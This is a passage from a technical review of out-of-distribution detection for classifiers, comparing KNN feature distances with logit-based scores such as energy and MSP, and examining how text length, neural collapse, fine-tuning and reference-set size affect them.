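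HazardDev, the baseline that Zhao and colleagues propose, adds up the signed differences between a patient's predicted risk and the training average in each interval. It therefore flags patients with a high predicted risk but not those with an unusually low one, so a very ill patient with an ordinary scan can be flagged as unfamiliar. It also adds little beyond what energy achieves with its sign reversed, which would score 58.6% on overall survival. However, an operator would first have to learn that the usual direction is wrong for this kind of model.

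Zhao and colleagues found that logit-based scores don't transfer safely to a new kind of output. They tested neither KNN nor the Mahalanobis distance, so their results don't show whether distances transfer. Distances are reasonable candidates for the same test because they don't rely on the meaning of the logits.

They also checked whether harmful shifts are easier to detect. Over the 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the correlation between the fall in the C-index and HazardDev's detection performance was 0.26, and the rank correlation was only 0.05. A detector's alarm therefore gave almost no indication of whether the predictions had become worse.

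### Harmful and harmless shift in tables

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to detect the harm directly. They study TabPFN and TabICL, large pretrained models that classify the rows of a table after reading labelled example rows, without any further training. Their method, CALD, judges a whole batch of new rows in four steps:

1. It sets aside some labelled ID rows as an anchor and records the model's predictions on the new, unlabelled batch.
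2. It briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to stay correct on the anchor while moving away from its own predictions on the new batch.
3. It measures the remaining error on the anchor.
4. It raises an alarm if this error is unusually low compared with earlier runs on batches known to be ID.

A low error is the warning sign because of how the two training goals interact. If the new rows resemble the anchor, the model can't change its predictions on them without also damaging its correct answers on the anchor, but it can do so with little damage to those answers if the new rows lie in a region where it is unsure.

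Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets at four levels of severity. It matched or beat 15 existing detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the harm rather than the size of the shift. They chose the 15 from the strongest published detectors, some of which use distances in feature space. The study compares CALD with the whole group, so it is not evidence for or against KNN in particular.

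The theoretical support is weaker than the experimental support. The main theorem applies only to very severe shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it, although the conflict between the two training goals did appear on nine of them. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with an intended false-alarm rate of α and *K* earlier runs, the true rate is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), or 6% for an intended rate of 5% and 99 runs. This limit requires fixed settings, but in the main comparison they chose the learning rate using known OOD data.

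CALD also has a different use from KNN or energy. A hospital can use it to detect that this month's patients have become harder to classify, but not to identify which patient's prediction a doctor should check.

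## Whether text length disturbs the distances

Texts from a new source often have a different typical length, so a detector that seems to respond to style or topic may partly be responding to length. Arora, Huang and He describe an extreme case in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They scored texts by their total log-probability under a language model, with long IMDB reviews as ID data and short SST-2 sentences as OOD data. Each token adds a negative number to the total, so the reviews scored lower than the sentences and the AUROC was close to 0%. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens, reached 96.9% on the same pair.

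Text length can affect KNN distances when the network turns the text into a single vector. The distance calculation itself doesn't sum over tokens.

### How a text becomes one vector

A language model such as RoBERTa splits a text into *N* tokens and computes a vector *h*ₜ for each. One way to get a single feature vector is mean pooling, which averages them:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t$$

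Another option is to use only the vector of a special marker placed before the first word, as BERT and RoBERTa classifiers usually do. Attention adds information from the other tokens to this vector, with weights that sum to one. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the vector as a weighted average too, though they acknowledge that this ignores several other operations in the network.

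In both cases, a longer text spreads the weight over more tokens and usually over more subjects. These models also accept a limited number of tokens, often 512, and the software drops the rest, so two long reviews with the same opening can get identical features.

A simple model shows what averaging does to distances. Suppose that every sentence has a vector of length one and that the cosine between any two different sentences is ρ. If one text averages *a* different sentences and another averages *b*, the cosine between the two texts is

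$$\cos = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{a}\right)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{b}\right)}}$$

For normalised vectors, the distance follows directly from the cosine:

$$d = \sqrt{2-2\cos}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the model gives these values:

| Sentences in the two texts | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

Averaging the vectors of different sentences partly cancels what is specific to each and keeps what they share. The averaged vectors have smaller norms, and after normalisation the shared part makes up more of each one. Repeating one sentence ten times would have no effect in this model, because the average of ten copies is the original vector.

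### Reddit comments cut to different lengths

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured how text length affects the cosine between embeddings of comments from two political forums on Reddit. Liu had earlier found that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022, judging by the average cosine between their embeddings. Liu and Shu attribute most of that result to changes in comment length.

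The vectors came from DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, with mean pooling over at most 256 tokens. Random pairs of comments had a mean cosine similarity of 0.879 when both had fewer than 15 words, and 0.970 when both had more than 120. These correspond to root-mean-square distances of 0.49 and 0.24 between the normalised vectors, so random pairs of long comments were about half as far apart as random pairs of short ones.

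Long and short comments may differ in subject and author as well as length. Liu and Shu therefore took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They did this with DeBERTa and with two encoders trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors, BGE and mpnet. For DeBERTa and BGE, the distances shrank:

| Encoder | Cosine, 10 words | Cosine, 150 words | Distance, 10 words | Distance, 150 words |
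|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

With mpnet, the cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so the distance stayed between 1.30 and 1.32. An encoder trained for sentence similarity can therefore show almost none of this effect, but the BGE results show that such training doesn't guarantee it.

The effect also depends on the texts. On answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, DeBERTa's cosine again rose with length. BGE's barely changed, and mpnet's fell until the texts reached about 40 words. So an operator can't predict even the direction of the effect for a new encoder and a new kind of text.

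Centring subtracts the average vector of all comments to remove the part they share. This alone leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, since it moves all points by the same amount. Distances change only if one then normalises the vectors again. When Liu and Shu centred and renormalised the DeBERTa vectors, the cosine was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150, which correspond to distances of 1.15, 1.40 and 1.17. Medium-length comments were now the furthest apart. They explain that very short and very long comments each occupy their own region, away from the overall average.

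### Length or change of topic

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) found that the vectors of longer texts crowd into a narrow space. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao and colleagues challenge the idea that length itself causes this crowding. They say the earlier paper attributes it to the attention mechanism, which smooths out more of the differences between tokens as a text grows. Gao and colleagues attribute it to pooling combined with changes of topic within the text.

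To separate length from topic, they built longer texts by repeating one sentence up to ten times, joining up to ten consecutive sentences, or joining up to ten random sentences from the same collection. They then measured the average cosine distance between the resulting texts.

With a large version of BGE and abstracts of scientific papers, repetition reduced the average distance slightly, consecutive sentences reduced it more, and random sentences reduced it about three times as much as repetition. This is good evidence that varied content matters more than the number of words. But repetition had some effect, which the simple averaging model doesn't predict, so length itself also seems to have a small effect.

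The experiments support this account better than one of the theorems does. Gao and colleagues prove that averaging each of *n* vectors with *k* randomly chosen others reduces the average distance, and that the reduction grows with *k*. However, their formula for distances based on the plain dot product limits the reduction to 1/*n* of the original distance, which is at most 0.02% with 5,000 sentences. The large effect comes from normalisation, because averaged vectors are shorter and have narrower angles between them once they are scaled back to length one. KNN detectors normalise their features, so the large effect applies to them.

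The paper also tested whether the crowding harms a search for similar texts. After ten repetitions, a search almost always returned the same nearest neighbour as before. With consecutive or random sentences, it did so at most about 70% of the time. The result on repetition is less reassuring for OOD detection. A search depends only on the order of the neighbours, which can stay the same while every distance shrinks, but a detector compares the distance with a fixed threshold.

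Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, concluded that length alone was unlikely to change the cosine similarity between text vectors much. He generated 490 paragraphs and eight paraphrases of each, some concise and some wordy, and encoded them with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. No single dimension of the vectors had a correlation with relative length stronger than 0.45 in either direction, and the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 around zero.

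Weak correlations in single dimensions can still add up to a strong overall effect, though. If 25 dimensions were uncorrelated with one another and each had a correlation of 0.2 with length, together they would determine length exactly. A spread of 0.2 is hard to explain by chance, which would produce a spread of about 0.015 over 4,410 independent texts and about 0.045 over 490. Foland also looked at combinations of dimensions, using principal components, and saw no strong pattern, which better supports his conclusion. The similarity between a paragraph and its paraphrase was high and flat when their lengths were close, but fell when the lengths differed greatly. He couldn't tell whether length or lost meaning caused the fall.

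The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cutting a comment to ten words also removes content, so topic could explain the shrinking distances that Liu and Shu found. Foland's paraphrases barely changed the meaning, so his test is most like the repetition test, where the effect was also small.

Gao and colleagues report the same trend for all five of their encoders, including mpnet, even though mpnet hardly reacted to length on Reddit. A likely reason for the disagreement is that a Reddit comment usually stays on one subject, unlike ten random sentences. If so, the same encoder could be stable on single-topic reviews and unstable on documents that cover many topics.

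### What this could mean for a KNN threshold

None of these three studies tested OOD detection, so the consequences for KNN are inferred. If longer texts lie closer together, KNN may classify a long OOD text as ID and a short ID text as OOD. A single threshold would then produce different error rates at different lengths, whether the number of words or the variety of topics brings the texts closer.

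In this invented example, half of the ID texts and half of the OOD texts are short. Within each group, KNN distances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. OOD texts are on average 0.06 further from the reference set than ID texts of the same length. The threshold accepts 95% of all ID texts.

| Texts | Mean KNN distance | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short, ID | 0.40 | 10% |
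| Long, ID | 0.20 | 0% |
| Short, OOD | 0.46 | 76% |
| Long, OOD | 0.26 | 0% |

The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as intended, but all the false alarms are on short texts, and the detector misses every long OOD text. The AUROC is 92% within each length group but only 71% when the groups are mixed. With a separate threshold for each length, the detector would wrongly reject 5% of ID texts and miss 36% of OOD texts in each group. This requires enough held-out ID texts of each length, but no OOD data.

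Length can also make a detector look better than it is. If all ID texts in the example were long and all OOD texts short, the AUROC would be almost 100%, even if the two groups differed only in length. The background-shift results of Baran and colleagues are consistent with this. KNN did much better when the OOD texts were shorter than the training texts, although their headline classifier detected long reviews almost perfectly.

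Distances between random texts are only a rough guide to the distance to the *k*-th neighbour. A short review such as "a great film" may have dozens of near copies in the reference set, which would give it a small KNN distance even if short texts are far apart on average. The KNN distance also depends on the lengths of the reference texts. In the averaging model, a long text is closer to short texts than short texts are to each other (0.81 against 1.00). But if a network puts long texts in a separate region, as DeBERTa seems to after centring, a long input could be far from a reference set that contains only short texts.

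### Why a fine-tuned classifier may behave differently

Liu and Shu used DeBERTa without fine-tuning it for any task. Fine-tuning changes the features, and a classifier may keep, strengthen or discard information about length, depending on whether length helps to predict the label.

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, tested how much information about text length BERT keeps. They trained a small classifier to predict which of six length classes a text belonged to, using only the vector of BERT's opening marker. Before fine-tuning, the classifier was right 72.6% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. After they fine-tuned BERT on four tasks that require deciding whether two texts match, accuracy was 70.7% for pairs of questions, 72.1% for pairs of tweets, 75.1% for searching short messages and 81.3% for choosing answers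 to questions.

Fine-tuning slightly reduced the length information in the features in two cases and increased it in the other two. In all four training sets, texts of very different length were less likely to match, so length was useful for predicting matches. It may be less useful for classifying topic or sentiment. The test shows that a classifier can predict length from the features, but it doesn't measure how much length changes the distances between them.

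The lengths of the training texts may matter too. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* that how evenly contrastive training spreads texts over the feature space depends strongly on the range of lengths in the training data. If the same is true of ordinary classifiers, one fine-tuned only on short headlines could treat long texts quite differently from one fine-tuned on whole reviews.

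Length can also affect the logits, since the network computes them from the same features. With mean pooling, a bias of zero and sentence vectors that don't depend on context, a text's logits are the average of its sentences' logits, weighted by sentence length. Suppose a film review has a favourable sentence with logits (4, −4) and an equally long unfavourable one with logits (−2, 2). The whole review then has logits (1, −1). Its MSP is 0.88 and its energy score is 1.1, compared with 0.9997 and 4.0 for the favourable sentence alone.

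In this example, the longer text appears less familiar under both logit-based scores, while averaging tends to bring its normalised features closer to those of other texts. The two kinds of score could therefore make opposite errors on long texts with mixed content. A long, consistently favourable review might instead give the network more evidence and raise its confidence. Switching from KNN to energy would not reliably remove the influence of length.

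### A test that separates length from dataset

A direct test would cut each of a set of long ID and OOD texts to several lengths, for example 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, while keeping the classifier and the reference set fixed. One would then compute the AUROC of KNN, energy and MSP for every combination of ID length and OOD length. Combinations with equal lengths would show how well a score detects the shift itself, and the others would show how much a difference in length raises or lowers the AUROC. Cutting a text can remove the words that indicate its label, so one should also report the classifier's accuracy at each length.

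In the second part, one would sort texts at their natural lengths into bins by length, compute the AUROC within each bin, and compare false-alarm rates across bins at a single threshold. With 1,000 ID texts per bin, a 5% false-alarm rate has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to reveal the differences that would matter to an operator. Binning alone wouldn't work for a pair such as SST-2 and IMDB, whose average lengths of 9.5 and 231 words leave little overlap, so the cut texts are needed too.

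Liu and Shu also devised a check that could be adapted to OOD detection. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from the whole collection, which preserved only the original comments' length. These placebo comments reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users that DeBERTa had seemed to show. To test a detector, one could replace each OOD text with a held-out ID text of the same length and recompute the AUROC. An AUROC well above 50% would mean that length alone makes texts look unfamiliar.

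No published study seems to have carried out the full test. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) comes closest. It sorted texts into up to ten bins by token count and sampled equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. It took the features from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, without fine-tuning it.

Matching the texts by length changed some results substantially. Before matching, the spam text messages were on average more than twice as long as the normal ones. For one score, based on how token vectors spread out and drift across layers, matching reduced the AUROC on this task from 91.9% to 53.0%. For another, based on how the distance to the ID data varies from layer to layer, the AUROC rose from 52.8% to 80.5%. Differences in length can therefore hide a useful signal as well as create a false one. Only 30% of the messages remained after matching, so the matched results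 apply only to the range of lengths that both groups share.

Saghir also compared a KNN distance with energy on length-matched texts. The KNN score averages the token vectors and uses the cosine distance to ten ID neighbours. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| ID texts → OOD texts | KNN | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic → toxic chatbot conversations | 33.6 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary → jailbreak prompts | 68.4 | 77.5 |
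| Ordinary → hateful tweets | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary → spam text messages | 92.5 | 33.8 |
| World news → sports news | 92.4 | 65.8 |

KNN detects more than length, since it still does very well on spam and sports news after the texts are matched by word count. On six datasets with new topics or new kinds of request, matched the same way, its AUROC ranged from 57.3% to 92.1%. But KNN isn't more stable than energy on the five tasks in the table, where its AUROC varies by 59 points and energy's by 44. Both fall to about 34% on their worst task.

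Energy is computed here from Qwen's next-token logits rather than a classifier's, so the results are weak evidence about energy in a text classifier. Saghir's table gives KNN figures only after matching, so they don't show how much length helped or harmed KNN before. He also reports one AUROC for all bins together and no false-alarm rates per bin, so it is unclear whether a single threshold would give similar false-alarm rates for short and long texts.

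One experiment measured a neighbour distance before and after matching text lengths, though it used nine summary features of each text instead of its embedding. With ironic tweets as OOD data, the AUROC was 39.7% before matching and 41.5% after, so length had little to do with the failure. Saghir found a more likely cause by examining a Mahalanobis distance on the same features. The ironic tweets were centred further from the ID data than the ordinary tweets, but they were also more tightly clustered. Many of them were therefore closer to the middle of the ID data than the scattered ordinary tweets. The toxic conversations showed the same pattern, and matching their lengths didn't correct the ranking.

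## How much depends on the trained model and the stored examples

A KNN distance depends on the network that computes the features and on the examples stored for comparison, while MSP and energy depend on the network alone. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised in 2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that detection depends mainly on the features a network has learned and less on the design of the score.

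### Which scores lead on which network

The study compared 20 scores on two main types of image network, a convolutional network trained from scratch (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT). The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The OOD datasets were sorted into near, mid and far by the distances between CLIP embeddings. Eleven of the scores use the logits or the classifier's confidence, and nine use the features. Plain KNN was not tested, so the study gives evidence about feature-based scores as a group. The closest score to KNN that it tested is NNGuide, which weights the energy score using nearest neighbours.

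Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores from best to worst for each combination of training method, training data and OOD dataset, instead of comparing averages. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. They then tested the scores in pairs and grouped those they could not distinguish from the top-ranked score or from one another.

| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the ViT |
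|---|---|---|
| Catching errors on ID data | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | energy, largest logit, NNGuide | no consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM measures the cosine similarity between an input's features and the typical features of a class, and fDBD uses the distance from the features to the decision boundaries. The kernel PCA error measures how badly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct a new feature vector. The study classifies pNML as a logit-based score.

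Energy is among the leading scores for near and mid shifts on VGG-13, but not on the ViT. CTM and fDBD also drop out of the leading group on the ViT. The exact membership of each leading group is somewhat uncertain, because a score can be included when the test had too little data to separate it from the best one. The tests also treat two related performance measures on the same models as separate observations, which probably overstates the evidence.

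*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap with results for plain KNN. The comparison follows the OpenOOD benchmark's rules and includes GEN, the logit-based score that measures how widely the probability spreads over the likely classes. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Network and training data | Near: KNN | Near: GEN | Far: KNN | Far: GEN |
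|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ResNet-18, 200 ImageNet classes | 81.6 | 83.7 | 93.2 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.1 | 76.9 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 74.1 | 76.3 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 71.6 | 79.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |

KNN beats GEN on far-OOD data with all four ResNets, but on near-OOD data only with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. These results resemble those on VGG-13, where logit-based scores were strongest on near-OOD data and feature-based scores improved relative to them as the shift grew. On the two transformers, GEN beats KNN in all four comparisons. GEN's lowest near-OOD result is also higher than KNN's, at 76.3% against 71.1%.

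### Neural collapse

To explain why the leaders change, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier turned to neural collapse, a pattern that the features of well-trained classifiers tend to approach:

1. Examples of the same class get almost identical features.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and stand at equal angles to one another. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.
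3. Each class's row in the weight matrix points in the same direction as its mean.
4. The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

They used eight measurements of how close a network comes to the first three properties, including the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between them.

Complete collapse would make KNN and the logits very similar. Suppose the overall mean and the biases are zero, and all stored examples of a class have the same features. As long as *k* is no larger than the number of stored examples per class, the KNN distance depends only on the angle to the nearest class mean μ:

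$$r_k(x) = \sqrt{2 - 2\max_c \cos(\phi(x),\mu_c)}$$

If *a* is the common length of the weight vectors, the largest logit is

$$\max_c f_c(x) = a\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\max_c \cos(\phi(x),\mu_c)$$

The two scores would then differ only in whether they use the length of the feature vector. KNN with *k* = 1 would also need only one stored image per class. Real networks don't fully reach this ideal case, and the further they are from it, the more the choice of score and stored examples can matter.

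Model configurations that differed more in the eight measurements of collapse also tended to differ more in the ranking of the scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier calculated both differences for every pair of configurations. The correlation between the two differences was 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.59 for the ViT. CTM did better in more collapsed networks, as the formulas above suggest, while scores based on gradients or reconstruction did better in less collapsed ones.

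These correlations don't show that collapse causes the change in rankings. The four training datasets have between 10 and 200 classes, and the number of classes could affect both the geometry of the features and the order of the scores.

### Choosing a detector from the features

If the geometry determines which scores work, we should be able to choose a detector for a new network without testing it on OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on the VGG-13 results and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. It shortlisted about four to six scores per network on average. They judged a shortlist by its regret, the gap in performance between the best score on the list and the best of all 20. Compared with always using CTM, the strongest single choice, the shortlist reduced regret by 51% for near-OOD data, 67% for mid-OOD and 84% for far-OOD.

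The comparison favours the predictor, because it counts the best of several scores on the predictor's list but only a single score for the alternative. An operator without OOD data wouldn't know which score on the list was best. A fairer comparison would have used a fixed list of five generally good scores as the alternative. Using the predictor also requires knowing whether to expect near, mid or far shifts, and the test covered only a transfer from one convolutional network to another. The predictor is a promising way to shortlist scores, but it can't yet be used to choose a single one.

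In a second experiment, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier changed the features directly, keeping only the main directions of the training features before computing the scores. On VGG-13, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, often by a lot. On the ViT, energy, MSP and several other logit-based scores also improved, but only slightly. The scores that measure distances or reconstruction errors changed the most. They therefore benefit more from suitable features, and unsuitable features probably harm them more as well.

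### How normalisation repaired the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance had a reputation for detecting OOD inputs well on CIFAR but poorly on ImageNet. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein traced much of the problem to OOD images with short feature vectors, which could score as in-distribution.

Consider an image that activates almost no features, so that its vector is close to zero. Its squared distance to a class mean is then about

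$$\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

For the training images, the average squared distance to their own class mean equals the number of features, because the covariance Σ is computed from the same deviations. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If a class mean lies 40 standard deviations from zero, the nearly empty vector has a squared distance of only 1,600 from that mean, so it would score as more familiar than a typical training image.

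Scaling every vector to length one prevents short vectors from receiving good scores just because they are short. Müller and Hein also found that the normalised features fitted the assumed Gaussian distribution better.

In the comparison that Yang, Kim and Bahk ran for CORE, normalisation raised the mean AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 66.3% to 81.1% on the ResNet-18 and from 63.6% to 82.5% on the ResNet-50. It added only 1 to 7 points on the WideResNet, the ViT and the Swin network. The gap between the best and the worst network shrank from 24 points to 8, close to the energy score's 7-point gap. Most of the Mahalanobis distance's instability across these networks therefore came from the lack of this preprocessing step.

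### The same KNN score on two image networks

The results depend on the network even when the features are normalised. Sun and colleagues always normalised the features for KNN, and they tested it on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained for ordinary classification on ImageNet. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD data | KNN, ResNet-50 | KNN, ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
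| iNaturalist | 59.8 | 7.3 | 17.6 |
| SUN | 68.9 | 48.4 | 80.5 |
| Places | 78.2 | 56.5 | 84.1 |
| Textures | 10.9 | 39.9 | 70.5 |
| Mean | 54.4 | 38.0 | 63.2 |

KNN does better on average with the ViT than with the ResNet, but it accepts almost four times as many Textures images, while accepting far fewer iNaturalist images. An operator who replaced the ResNet with the ViT and kept the same detector would have to test it again. Sun and colleagues didn't report results for the energy score on this ViT, so the table can't show whether a logit-based score would have changed less.

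The training method can matter as much as the architecture, as the 16-point gain of Ghosal and colleagues on CIFAR-100 showed.

### What fine-tuning does to text features

For text, much of the debate has been about fine-tuning. In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues compared KNN on RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent.

| ID data → OOD data | Before fine-tuning | After ten epochs |
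|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 100.0 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 41.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 98.8 / 1.9 | 95.1 / 29.2 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 96.7 / 21.0 | 86.5 / 74.1 |
| News topics → other news topics | 81.6 / 84.5 | 92.5 / 46.5 |

Fine-tuning makes OOD detection worse when the OOD texts come from another source, and better when they come from the same source but cover new topics. Before fine-tuning, the newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, with class means only 1.5 degrees apart on average, and texts from other sources fall outside it. After a single epoch, the class means are about 91 degrees apart, and texts from other sources often land in the space between the classes, which makes them harder to detect. The separation helps with new topics because known and new topics are hard to tell apart when all news is in one cluster.

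*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about changes unrelated to the classes. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on ID data rose while the AUROC for detecting such changes fell. The features also became less useful for predicting two general properties of a text, its length and whether neighbouring words had been swapped. The paper therefore attributes the poorer detection to the loss of general linguistic information, but the evidence is a correlation over the course of training, when many other things also change.

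Newsgroup posts differ greatly in length from the sentences in several of the OOD datasets, and Uppaal and colleagues didn't match the texts by length. The pretrained model may therefore be partly detecting length, which makes the near-perfect results before fine-tuning less impressive.

Longer training narrows KNN's lead over energy on other datasets as well as on IMDB with SST-2. Between the first and the tenth epoch, the lead shrank from 8.5 to 6.9 points of AUROC on 20 Newsgroups with RTE as OOD data, and from 11.7 to 5.8 points on the news topics. In these tests, energy improved while KNN got slightly worse. Baran and colleagues trained their classifiers for about as long or longer, yet KNN still led by 13.5 points on IMDB with SST-2, so the number of epochs can't explain all the differences between the two studies.

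Contrastive training helped KNN a lot on images but did little on these text datasets. After ten epochs, it left KNN's AUROC almost unchanged on newsgroups and news, and lowered it from 86.5% to 83.8% on IMDB with SST-2.

An operator could use a fine-tuned copy of the model for classification and a copy that hasn't been fine-tuned for KNN. This would restore sensitivity to changes of source, but every text would have to go through a second network. KNN would also measure a text's distance from the stored examples using the representations of a model that doesn't make the prediction. This approach wouldn't work for energy, because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has no logits trained for the task.

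Both studies used models that are now old, and newer results are mixed. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text. A simple classifier on frozen features, fitted to about 25 labelled texts per class, scored 0.893 on text from unseen generators, while a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts scored 0.831. This supports the view that fine-tuning can add information that doesn't transfer, although the classifier learned from labelled examples and did not use distances. But in Saghir's tests with Qwen3-0.6B, also without fine-tuning, KNN's AUROC was as low as 33.6% on toxic conversations, so avoiding fine-tuning is not enough to make KNN reliable.

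### How many examples to store

KNN needs stored examples as well as a suitable network, and researchers disagree on how many examples it needs. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of ImageNet's training images worked about as well as the full set. The mean AUROC on their ordinary ResNet-50 was 84.6% with the 1% sample and 84.4% with the full set. On the contrastively trained network, the corresponding figures were 90.6% and 90.9%.

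They reduced *k* along with the reference set, from 1,000 to 10. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so the 1,000 nearest neighbours of a typical image can all belong to its own class. A 1% sample has only about 13 images per class. If *k* stayed at 1,000, the neighbours would come from at least 77 classes, and the distance would be a poor measure of whether the input resembles any one of them. With *k* = 10, the neighbours can again all belong to one class.

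The size of a class was also the limit for *k* that Uppaal and colleagues found on newsgroup posts.

Yang, Kim and Bahk got a very different result for small reference sets. The table gives the mean AUROC, in per cent, over their eight OOD datasets for ImageNet.

| Score and share of images stored | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, 1% | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 67.1 |
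| KNN, 10% | 73.3 | 37.0 | 71.4 | 60.6 |
| KNN, 100% | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 81.1 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis, 1% | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis, 100% | 83.9 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| Energy, none stored | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

KNN on the ViT does worse than chance with 1% of the images and even worse with 10%. It reaches a normal level only with the full set.

### Comparing the two experiments

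The two studies don't directly contradict each other on transformers, because Sun and colleagues tested small reference sets only on ResNet-50 networks. Even the ResNet-50 models differ, since Sun and colleagues trained their own while Yang, Kim and Bahk downloaded a standard one. The test data also differ, because the CORE comparison includes near-OOD datasets. But on the four datasets both studies used, KNN with 1% of the images still averaged 78.5% in the CORE comparison and 84.6% in the earlier one.

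The choice of *k* could account for part of the gap. Yang, Kim and Bahk don't give their value or say whether they reduced it for smaller reference sets. A fixed *k* larger than 13 would exceed the number of stored images per class at 1%. But the choice of *k* can't explain the whole pattern. A fixed *k* should do less damage at 10%, where each class has about 128 images, yet KNN did worse there than at 1% on both transformers.

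They also don't say whether they normalised the features for KNN, which lowered FPR95 by 61 points in the ImageNet test by Sun and colleagues. On the ViT with 1% of the images, KNN's FPR95 was 97.7%, slightly worse than random scores. Missing normalisation might explain that result, but it wouldn't alone explain why the full set works so much better than a tenth of it.

NNGuide used the same stored images as plain KNN but measures angles, which don't depend on the length of the vectors. On the Swin network with 10% of the images, NNGuide reached 89.7%, compared with 84.0% for energy alone and 71.4% for plain KNN. The stored examples therefore contained useful information, and plain KNN's low score probably came more from how it computed or used its distances than from a lack of examples.

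Other tests also make it unlikely that KNN generally fails on this kind of transformer. In the comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, which used a ViT-B/16 from a different source, KNN averaged about 84% over five OOD datasets. In the CORE comparison, KNN with 1% of the images averaged 47% on the same five. Sun and colleagues also got good results with KNN on their ViT-B/16.

Sampling chance is a poor explanation, since a tenth of ImageNet is still about 128,000 images. The most likely cause is some combination of the particular model and the settings of the KNN baseline, but the published details are not enough to confirm this. Running KNN on the same ViT with normalised features and several values of *k* at each sample size would settle the question.

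### Is hubness to blame?

Yang, Kim and Bahk blame hubness, a problem with nearest-neighbour searches in high-dimensional spaces. Some stored points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points, while others are nearest neighbours of none. If OOD inputs lie close to hubs, their distances can be small, and the detector can mistake them for in-distribution inputs.

Hubness is common in image features. *GICDM* (2026) reports measuring it in several widely used embeddings. Even in the least affected case, ImageNet images with DINOv2 features, the most frequent 1% of points appeared more than four times as often as average among the five nearest neighbours of other points, and 10% of points never appeared. Without hubness, the most frequent 1% would appear only slightly more than twice as often as average.

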